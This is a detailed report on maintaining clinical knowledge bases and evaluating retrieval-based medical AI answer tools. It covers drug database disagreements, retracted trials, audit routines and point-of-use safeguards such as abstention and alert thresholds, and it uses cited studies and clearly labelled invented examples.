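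Stated time limits vary widely. OncoKB's staff promise to answer enquiries within 72 hours but allow up to 12 months to add newly published data. Under a 12-month limit, a COVID-19 entry could have left out the RECOVERY results, published in July 2020, until July 2021. If a laboratory submits a classification that conflicts with a ClinGen panel's in a medically important way, the panel contacts the laboratory within three months. Full guidelines take longer to develop, traditionally 18 to 24 months according to Altammami and colleagues.

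These are policies and typical durations, so they do not show how long important changes take to reach the knowledge base. UpToDate claims "continuous" updating, which sets no limit on the delay. A hospital could measure the delay itself by selecting 20 important changes from the past year, such as drug safety warnings and major trials, and noting when each was published and when the knowledge base first reflected it. The longest delay matters as much as the median, because one missed safety warning can harm many patients.

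### Why drug databases disagree

Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the databases listed 1,143 interacting drug pairs.

| Listed in | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One database only | 799 | 69.9% |
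| Two databases | 237 | 20.7% |
| All three | 107 | 9.4% |

Even among the 107 drug pairs listed in all three databases, only 39 had the same severity rating in each. Micromedex rated the interaction between apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and the painkiller diclofenac as major, while Drugs.com rated it as moderate and Lexicomp rated it as minor.

Part of the disagreement comes from different inclusion rules. Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* generally requires evidence such as a human study with at least six subjects or a convincing case report, and excludes interactions known only from laboratory or animal work. The Medical Letter's *Drug Interactions*, another checker, includes theoretical interactions predicted from a drug's properties. Micromedex listed the fewest pairs in the comparison (414, against 582 and 598), which is consistent with its policy. Merative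 presents its shorter list as a way to reduce alert fatigue, but the policy includes no figures on whether patients are safer.

Shareef and colleagues had no reference labels, so their results do not show which database was right. A pair that appears in only one database may be a false alarm there or an omission in the other two. Agreement with a single database is therefore weak evidence that an AI tool's answer about an interaction is correct. If the databases disagree about a serious interaction, a pharmacist should read the underlying studies.

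A missing warning is also ambiguous. When The Medical Letter's program has no entry for a pair of drugs, it displays "No Interactions Found", whether or not anyone has studied the pair. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found that Drugs.com did not index 43 of the psychotropic drugs the researchers looked up, including tiapride, a treatment for alcohol withdrawal. The Dutch team plans to publish its reasons for dismissing an interaction, which would let users distinguish "assessed and unimportant" from "never assessed". A knowledge base that feeds a language model needs the same distinction, because the model could otherwise reassure users about a pair that nobody has assessed.

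### Gaps for rare conditions

Entries on rare conditions contain little evidence because there are few patients to study. ClinGen's panel on inherited heart muscle disease, for example, counts finding a variant in at least 15 unrelated patients with the disease as strong evidence that the variant is harmful, at least six as moderate evidence, and at least two as supporting evidence. A variant found in only one family cannot meet even the lowest threshold, although other evidence, such as laboratory experiments, may still settle its classification.

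*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) reports that major databases still have important gaps for rare variants and underrepresented populations. These two gaps can make each other worse. The heart disease panel treats a variant's near absence from large population studies as moderate evidence of harm. If those studies included few people of a patient's ancestry, a harmless variant that is common in that group could look rare. İlgen and colleagues argue that better language models cannot fill such gaps, because the biological evidence does not exist yet.

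### Retracted studies that stay in use

Journals retract studies when they discover fraud or serious errors, but the results may already have spread. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included their data. They recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%.

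A hypothetical example shows how one trial can do this. Four trials each compare 200 treated patients with 200 untreated ones.

| | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound trials | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Retracted trial | 4 of 200 (2%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| All four | 64 of 800 (8%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |

The treatment appears to prevent a third of deaths when all four trials are pooled, but that benefit disappears when the retracted trial is removed. Xu and colleagues found that retractions changed the results more often in reviews that pooled fewer studies. Their percentages apply only to pooled results that contained a retracted trial, so they do not mean that 8.4% of all medical evidence gives the wrong direction of effect.

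The researchers also traced 68 reviews with seriously distorted conclusions to 157 guideline documents. They did not establish how many recommendations would change or whether patients were harmed. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Stricter rules on commercial ties would probably have prevented few of these cases, since industry funded only 34 of the 1,330 trials.

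An entry may cite a review that includes a retracted trial without citing the trial itself, so editors need a list of the trials behind each review. They can regularly compare this list with Retraction Watch, the database that Xu and colleagues used, and then use the linked facts to find every affected recommendation. The entry should carry a warning until someone has regraded the evidence. Editors should expect long delays before they can add a warning, because half of the retracted trials were retracted more than 21 months after publication.

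### Local additions and who owns them

Hospitals add their own material to published knowledge bases. UpToDate's *Drug referential content and tools* describes how users can consult their hospital's formulary (the list of drugs it stocks or prefers) within the product. Other additions might include antibiotic choices that reflect local resistance, or rules for transferring patients. The hospital cannot assume that the publisher's editors have checked these additions.

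Suppose a hospital copies an antibiotic dose from a published entry into its own protocol, and the publisher later lowers the dose for patients with kidney disease. A search would then return both doses, and a language model might quote either. UpToDate links its treatment pathways to the topics they are based on, so a relevant revision to a topic triggers a review of the pathway. A hospital could link its protocols to their published sources in the same way.

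Each local entry also needs an owner with the authority to change it, such as the lead pharmacist for infections. The hospital should assign ownership to a post, because a named owner may leave. If a protocol departs from published advice, the owner should record why, for example because local bacteria often resist the recommended drug. The entry should show clearly that it is local and drop out of search results if nobody has reviewed it by its expiry date.

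Organisations can also share ownership of a knowledge base. *Computer-Interpretable Domain Knowledge for Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* describes the G-Standaard, a Dutch drug database that the healthcare organisations using it help fund. Working groups of pharmacists, general practitioners and specialists develop and review its alerts. This spreads the cost of expert review across many users, though each organisation still needs someone responsible for its local exceptions.

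### Using AI to curate the entries

Language models could speed up much of this work. Altammami and colleagues reviewed 47 studies published by the end of 2025 that tested automation in guideline development. Performance varied greatly by task.

| Task | Method and year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant studies | Expanded search terms, 2015 | Missed 20% |
| Finding relevant studies | Search by meaning, 2008 | Missed 60%; 12% of those selected were irrelevant |
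| Classifying 385 notes on genes and drugs | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2025 | 6.5% and 7.3% wrong |
| Rating evidence for GRADE | Trained language model, 2023 | F1 of 0.78 for risk of bias, 0.31 for inconsistency |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The low score for inconsistency is a reason not to treat GRADE as one task, since a tool may handle some of its five problems well and others badly.

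Language models also tended to give finished guidelines higher scores than human reviewers did on AGREE II, a standard quality checklist. Their scores were 12.5% higher on average in one study and 22 to 60 percentage points higher in another, depending on the part of the checklist. A team that used such a model to decide which guidelines to trust would accept weaker ones.

All of these systems predate the best models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors. The larger gap is that none of the 47 studies demonstrated a validated system that ran from literature search to finished appraisal in a working guideline programme. There was also almost no evidence on patient safety or cost.

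Publishers have been cautious about generative AI. UpToDate bars outside contributors from using it to create or maintain content, but its own editorial staff may use approved tools for limited purposes, such as assigning keywords or sorting alerts about new literature. The policy does not describe how the publisher detects violations by outside authors, who could easily use a chatbot unnoticed.

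AI could reasonably propose new studies to include and draft the extracted data, while experts grade the evidence and approve the recommendation. As with unflagged scans, the experts also need to check a random sample of the studies the AI rejected. They should compare the extracted doses, patient groups and outcomes with the original paper, because a wrong dose can affect every patient whose doctor relies on the entry.

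## Connecting a language model to the knowledge base and checking its answers

A language model can answer a clinical question from its training, but its training data stops at a certain date, and a reader cannot see where the answer came from. Developers use retrieval-augmented generation to address both problems. Software fetches passages from a chosen collection, and the model uses them to write its answer and cites them. One example is OpenEvidence, an advertising-funded search tool for doctors. By April 2026 it had licensed content from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA journals and Cochrane, according to the product review *OpenEvidence*. The clinical references UpToDate and ClinicalKey now have similar tools, UpToDate Expert AI and ClinicalKey AI.

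### One dosing question, step by step

Drug A is an invented antibiotic, and the table is its invented entry, revised in March 2026. Creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys filter the blood.

| Creatinine clearance (mL per minute) | Dose of drug A |
|---|---|
| Above 50 | 500 mg every 8 hours |
| 30 to 50 | 500 mg every 12 hours |
| Below 30, not on dialysis | 250 mg every 12 hours |
| On dialysis | 250 mg once a day |

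A doctor asks what dose to give a 78-year-old who has a creatinine clearance of 25 and is not on dialysis. The right answer is 250 mg every 12 hours, but an error can occur at any step.

1. Split and index the entries. Software cuts each entry into passages and indexes them, either by the words they contain or by lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. If it cuts the table in half, the lower rows lose their column headings.
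2. Interpret the question. The software turns the question into a search. If it replaces "clearance of 25" with "kidney failure", it may find the dialysis dose, which is for a different population and half of what this patient needs.
3. Fetch and rank passages. The software scores the passages against the search and gives the best few to the model. It may miss the table and fetch only a general paragraph with the standard dose. It may also rank a 2023 version of the entry first, which gave 500 mg every 12 hours to patients like this one.
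4. Write the answer. The model may read the wrong row of the current table and also arrive at 500 mg every 12 hours.
5. Attach citations. The model may give the right dose but cite a study of drug A that included nobody with kidney disease.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes real errors of these kinds. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model used them. In a child's case, the model first guessed parvovirus, so the software searched for parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. Another answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine which dose was safe.

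### How often the steps fail

Kim and colleagues followed 200 questions through the whole process, half from patients and half in the style of US medical exams. For each question they listed the facts that an adequate answer must contain. The software then fetched 16 passages from a collection of journal articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Medical students and doctors judged the passages and the answers.

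On average, 3.5 of the 16 passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none were.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential facts in the fetched passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Essential facts in the passages the model cited | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Answers without a factual error, no retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers without a factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

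The drop in the last two rows may be partly due to chance, since there were only 200 questions. The omissions are more informative. For essential facts that the search failed to support, Llama's completeness score was 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it. The model apparently left out facts it would otherwise have included because the retrieved passages did not mention them.

Both models are old, and better search methods exist. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose guideline sections from short summaries and found the right section more often than keyword search or a vector index did.

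### What to measure

Each step needs its own measure, because a single accuracy figure cannot tell the hospital what to repair.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Retrieval rate | Share of questions for which the right passage is among those fetched |
| Support | Share of statements in the answers that their sources support |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to |
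| Completeness | Share of essential facts, listed in advance by an expert, that the answers contain |
| Correct refusal | Share of questions with no answer in the collection that the tool declines to answer |

Support and citation accuracy can differ widely. If an answer makes ten statements, with correct citations for six and none for the other four, its citation accuracy is 100% and its support is 60%. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) separates both measures from correctness, because sources can be wrong or irrelevant to the case.

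An answer about drug A might say that the drug treats this infection, that adults take 500 mg every 8 hours, that treatment lasts seven days, and that nausea is the most common side effect, citing the current entry for each statement. The answer would score 4 out of 4 for both support and citation accuracy, but the patient would receive 1,500 mg a day, three times the correct dose of 500 mg.

Completeness can reveal this error if the expert listed the essential facts for this patient. Suppose those facts are the reduced dose, the length of treatment and the need to repeat the kidney test. The answer contains one of the three, so its completeness is 33%. If the expert had listed general facts about drug A, the answer might have scored 100% on completeness too.

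A stricter definition of support also helps. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reports about patients' records, counts a claim as supported only if the cited evidence belongs to the right patient and hospital encounter and fits the timing. For a knowledge base, reviewers could require that the cited passage apply to the patient's population and come from the current version.

### Quotes that leave out part of the claim

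A citation to a 100-page guideline does not help a doctor with two minutes, so some tools quote the relevant text. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with 14 models and 222 questions written by a language model from four heart and diabetes guidelines. They gave every model the same retrieved sections. Software checked that each quote appeared in the source, and an LLM judge decided whether the quotes supported the whole claim.

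| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's quotes were real, but most of them covered only part of the claim. For drug A, a model might quote "250 mg every 12 hours" and leave out "below 30, not on dialysis", which is the part the doctor needs to check. The last column shows that the sections usually contained the missing support. The 37.1% is therefore a good indication of how often a doctor would have to open the guideline, but not of how often Claude Opus 5 was right. A hospital also can't assume that a more capable model quotes better, since GPT-5 mini did much better than Claude Opus 5.

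### Independent tests of clinical answer tools

Three comparisons from 2026 reached conflicting results. Researchers at NYU Langone Health ranked general models above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians preferred OpenEvidence. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) found fewer potentially harmful errors in four clinical tools than in 20 general models.

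| | NYU study | Feng, Patel and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, AMBOSS, Glass Health |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 models |
| Questions | 500 from public test sets, 100 from physicians | 620 from physicians | 100 requests for specialist advice, each with ten variants |
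| Judges | Three AI models for the 500, 12 physicians for the 100 | 149 physicians | LLM judge applying ratings by 29 physicians |
| Funding and interests | OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest; the lead researcher says the team made the required disclosures | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the raters; no author works for it | University, government and charitable grants; some authors consult for Google or Meta |

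The NYU study's peer reviewers pointed out that the general models may have seen the public test questions during training. The 100 physicians' questions avoid this problem, and the general models led on those too. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. OpenEvidence said the NYU team had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the study after the company refused.

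Feng, Patel and colleagues showed physicians pairs of answers without naming the tools. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. (A tool that won 40 comparisons out of 100, lost 15 and tied 45 would lead by 25.) This result is weaker than it looks because only 149 of the 12,000 physicians that OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and they took a median of about two minutes per comparison, too little to check many facts. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, but the physicians in that analysis saw no citations. Their ratings probably reflect a general impression of each answer as much as its accuracy.

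Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring patient safety by having specialists rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much harm would follow from doing or omitting them. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The judge often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it, so the rates are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating harm to real patients.

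Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools. Doximity nonetheless claimed first place in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026), as did AMBOSS in its *Independent benchmark* (2026). OpenEvidence's chief executive objected to "re-tests" of systems that can remember the questions, according to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026). Wu and colleagues had asked the clinical vendors not to retain the questions and had kept 70% of the cases unpublished. No system did suspiciously better on the published cases.

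The results of smaller studies also conflict. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT-4o was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about heart valve treatment. In *Battle of the Bots*, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot did best among 15 tools on bone and joint infections. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence and rated about 88% of its answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but these clinicians were also the paper's authors, and they didn't compare OpenEvidence with anything else.

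None of these three larger comparisons included ClinicalKey AI, so a hospital that uses it would need its own test. Researchers may focus on OpenEvidence because it is well known. It accounted for 98.7% of web searches for the leading AI clinical reference tools up to mid-2025, according to *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool*.

### Does a curated collection still make answers more accurate?

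The comparisons of finished products can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their models, instructions and layout. Feng, Patel and colleagues even let the general models search the web, so every system in their study could retrieve sources. Researchers have to test the same model with and without retrieval.

Kim and colleagues did this on 2,374 medical exam and research questions. They also tried an improved method, in which the model drafts an answer, the software searches with that draft, and a filter removes irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

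| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

The last figure could be due to chance, but the trend is clear. Stronger models have already learned most of what such questions test, so retrieved passages add little, and irrelevant ones can cause errors. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on published clinical cases by 5.0 points.

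These results come from a broad collection that included Wikipedia, and a carefully maintained one might do better. The questions also covered mostly established knowledge. A model can't get a hospital's preferred antibiotic or last month's guideline revision from its training, so retrieval is still necessary for such facts. For established facts, a curated collection probably adds little accuracy to the best models, and its main benefit is that doctors can check the answer, provided the citations are good. The clinical tools led in two of the three comparisons, but this may be more because their developers tuned them for doctors than because of their collections.

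A hospital can test this on its own questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested models on the same question with no abstract, the correct abstract, a random abstract, or up to three abstracts from a search. Suppose a hospital runs this test with passages from its knowledge base, and the model scores 88% with no passage, 97% with the correct one, 80% with a random one and 90% with those the search finds. The correct passage raises the score by 9 points but the search results raise it by only 2, so the hospital should improve the search before it pays for a better model. The study ran this comparison only on questions the model had first answered wrongly. A hospital should also include questions the model first answered correctly, or it won't notice when retrieval makes a correct answer wrong.

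### What legal research tools add

Lawyers met these problems early because courts check citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though some were sold as free of hallucinations. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) puts the figure for GPT-4 without such tools at 43%. As the comparison with GPT-4 shows, these results are too old to use for judging the same products today.

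*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems, not commercial products, on 317 questions about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The best system combined keyword search with GPT-5. On the data protection questions, 1.5% of its statements lacked support or contradicted the evidence, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such statement. Its answers averaged 18 statements, and if each had a 1.5% chance of error, about 24% of answers would contain an error. A vendor can therefore make a tool sound much safer by reporting errors per statement instead of per answer.

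On the civil code, 8% of the same system's answers contained an error. Counting only contradictions gave 17%. This narrower count can't be higher if both use the same labels, so the 8% figure may be unreliable. Das and colleagues also wrote or collected 142 questions by hand and found high error rates on those with a false premise, where the tool has to correct the user before answering.

Real court filings still contain such errors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Wider use of AI and closer checking by courts would both raise this count, so it does not show that the tools got worse. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

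A citation to a real case can also be inadequate. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority must support the proposition in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and in the right kind of proceeding. Like the 2023 entry for drug A, a ruling that a higher court has since overturned can match the wording of an answer even though the advice is wrong.

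### An audit routine for answer tools

The routine below suits a hospital that has bought an answer tool or built one. The sizes are illustrative.

| Set | Size | What reviewers check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 100 | Essential facts, doses and citations | Monthly, and after every known update |
| Questions whose answer recently changed | 20, renewed each quarter | Whether the tool gives the new answer and cites the new version | Quarterly |
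| Unanswerable questions | 40 | Whether the tool declines, or corrects a false premise | Quarterly |
| Real queries | 60, drawn at random | Whether the answer was right for the patient | Quarterly |

Pharmacists and specialists write the essential facts for the fixed questions before they see any output. Some questions should come in pairs that differ in a detail that matters. For example, if the clearance changes from 25 to 90, the dose of drug A must change, so a tool that gives the same dose twice has not accounted for kidney function. Other pairs should differ only in an irrelevant detail, because Wu and colleagues found that such changes worsened the answers of every system they tested. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so reviewers should compare the answers case by case with last month's, as they would after a scribe update.

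To test the tool on questions whose answers have recently changed, the hospital can reuse the safety warnings and trials it selected to measure how quickly the knowledge base is updated. If the knowledge base has the new dose but the tool still gives the old one, the fault is in the search or the model.

The unanswerable set might include drug pairs that nobody has assessed and drugs missing from the collection. Reviewers also need to count how often the tool declines questions it could have answered, since a tool that always declines would score 100% on correct refusal. If a tool declines 34 of the 40 unanswerable questions, its correct refusal rate is 85%, and if it also declines 8 of the 100 fixed questions, its wrong refusal rate is 8%.

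Real queries are often shorter than test questions. A doctor may type only "dose of drug A". The answer "500 mg every 8 hours" would be correct for that question but dangerous for a patient with a clearance of 25. Reviewers therefore need the patient's record as well as the query, and they should open each citation. Reviewing 60 queries a quarter takes ten hours at ten minutes each. LLM judges can help sort the answers, with the limits already described for clinical notes.

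For each wrong answer, the reviewer works through the steps in order:

- Did the collection contain the right passage, in its current version?
- Did the software fetch it?
- Did the model use it correctly?
- Did the citation support the sentence?

If the model wrongly answers 500 mg every 12 hours for drug A, it could have used the outdated entry or misread a row of the table. The fix is to remove the old version from the search in the first case, and to change the table format or the model in the second. Auditors can tell which error occurred only if they have a log of the passages the system fetched.

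A hospital that buys its tool may see only the answers and citations. Feng, Patel and colleagues found no version number for OpenEvidence and could identify the system they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026. The contract should therefore give the hospital access to the fetched passages and their dates.

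## Limiting the harm of a wrong output at the point of use

Audits reduce wrong outputs but never eliminate them, so hospitals also need safeguards between the output and the patient. For example, if an answer tool recommends too high a dose of a drug, the patient is not harmed as long as the ordering software blocks the dose or the doctor notices the mistake.

### Restricted scope and fixed rules

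The earliest safeguard is to prevent a tool from processing cases it was not built or tested for. Before a scan reaches the tool, ordinary software can check the patient's age and the type of scan, and mark unsuitable scans as "not processed".

The evidence for a tool also limits its scope. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the tool. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment and those who came for vaccinations or routine antenatal care, so its results do not show how safe the tool is for these patients.

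Ordering software can check a tool's output against fixed rules. For a patient with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min who is not on dialysis, the rule for drug A allows at most 500 mg a day. If the tool suggests 500 mg every 12 hours, the software can block the order because the daily total is 1,000 mg. This check needs a recent clearance result, so the software should prompt the user for one if the record has none. A maximum dose will not catch a tool's mistaken suggestion of the dialysis dose, which is too low for this patient, or the right dose of the wrong drug.

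Some of AI Consult's rules are instructions to the language model, such as the examples Penda gave it in which missing vital signs lead to the most serious alert. The model may occasionally fail to follow such an instruction, whereas ordinary code will detect an empty blood pressure field every time.

Penda used fixed decision trees in 2019 and 2020. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The trees covered only some common conditions. Fixed rules therefore suit a short list of dangerous, clearly defined errors, and a hospital needs other safeguards for the rest.

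### Confidence checks and abstention

Abstention means that a tool gives no answer when it is too uncertain, and passes the case to a person. This requires an estimate of the tool's uncertainty, which many commercial image-reading tools do not supply. They return only a label, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding", and the hospital cannot inspect the model.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), which researchers at Stanford built. Five models, each with a different design, read the same head scan as a commercial tool that detects bleeding, and each gives its own yes-or-no answer. The share that match the tool's answer, from 0% to 100%, shows how far a radiologist should trust that answer.

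The researchers tested the EMM with an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 head scans, 45% of which showed bleeding.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If the tool abstained unless all five agreed, it would answer 55% of the scans, and its error rate on those would be 8.5% instead of 20%. Radiologists would have to read the other 1,302 scans without its help, so abstention is useful only if they have time to do so.

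The method's weakness is that the models share errors. If each of the five were wrong on 20% of scans, independently of the others and of the tool, all five would repeat about one in 3,000 of the tool's errors. In the test, they repeated 138 of the tool's 592 errors, or 23%. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeding, or something that looks like bleeding, such as calcification. All five models were also trained on the same public collection of scans, and the researchers do not know whether the commercial tool was too.

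Of the 138 shared errors, 117 were bleeds that all six models missed. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement could give clinicians false confidence in such cases. A radiologist should therefore look harder when the models disagree, but no less carefully than usual when they agree.

The researchers set a separate low-confidence threshold for each kind of answer. A "bleeding" result counted as low confidence if at least three of the five disagreed with it, and a "no bleeding" result only if all five did. They then estimated the effect of having radiologists reread every low-confidence scan.

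| Share of scans with bleeding | "Bleeding" results: gain in accuracy | Needless rereads | "No bleeding" results: gain in accuracy | Needless rereads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that when bleeding is rare, warnings about "no bleeding" results are not worth the extra work, because the share of scans reread needlessly (1.4%) is larger than the gain in accuracy (0.41%, relative to the tool's accuracy without the EMM). But this comparison gives a needless reread the same weight as a missed bleed. By a rough calculation from their figures, if 5% of scans show bleeding, the warnings would find about 38 missed bleeds per 10,000 scans and cause about 140 needless rereads. Most hospitals would probably accept fewer than four extra readings for each bleed found.

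These gains are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that radiologists always get the reread scans right. The researchers did not test how radiologists behave when they see the warnings. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, and that each new use needs its own labelled training data. A small hospital could find this data hard to supply.

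### Setting the alert threshold

If a tool does give an answer, its threshold determines whether anyone receives an alert. The department with the 10,000-scan image reader might lower its threshold to catch more cases.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Cases found | 180 | 190 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,470 |
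| Positive predictive value | 27% | 11% |

The department finds 10 more cases a month and gets 980 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if finding one more case justifies 98 false alarms. That depends on what an alert does. If it pages a doctor at night, 980 more calls a month would be intolerable. If it only moves a scan up the queue, a single false alarm does little harm, but the priority queue grows from 670 scans to 1,660, and patients who are bleeding wait behind more patients who are not.

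The calculation also assumes that staff respond to alerts as reliably as before. Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many unhelpful ones, can cancel the benefit. If radiologists had acted on all 180 correct flags at the original threshold, overlooking just 10 of the 190 correct flags at the lower threshold would erase the gain.

### Alert fatigue and overrides in Kenya

Penda faced this problem while developing AI Consult. The model checks the notes each time a clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medication. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, or red for a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

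Early versions raised red alerts about missing details of the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A software fault also meant that half-written notes were checked again whenever a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which produced more alerts. Green results were initially invisible, so clinicians paused in case an alert was still coming. Penda added a green tick.

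Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. It ran the tool in silent mode for clinicians without access, so it could compare them with clinicians who saw the alerts. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians often missed or ignored the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

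A hospital that copies this measure should not treat a low rate as proof of good care. A clinician can clear a red alert by following bad advice or by rewording the note until the alert disappears, and rewarding low rates could encourage both. The colours were also only a rough guide to quality. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis check was red and in 21% of those where it was green. Errors in the choice of tests were about equally common at every colour.

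In the later randomised trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The reviewers considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice entirely in only 232, so most of the unjustified decisions came after they had followed at least part of it. Many of these would have counted as successes under a simple override rate. An audit of alerts should therefore record which part of the advice the clinician used and whether leaving out the rest was reasonable.

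### Presenting the evidence

How an output is presented affects whether a clinician notices a mistake in it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with or without advice from GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

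| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation attached to the wrong diagnosis was correct. Radiologists counted as having "followed" the list if they gave the diagnosis at the top of it. The result for the list is surprising, because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

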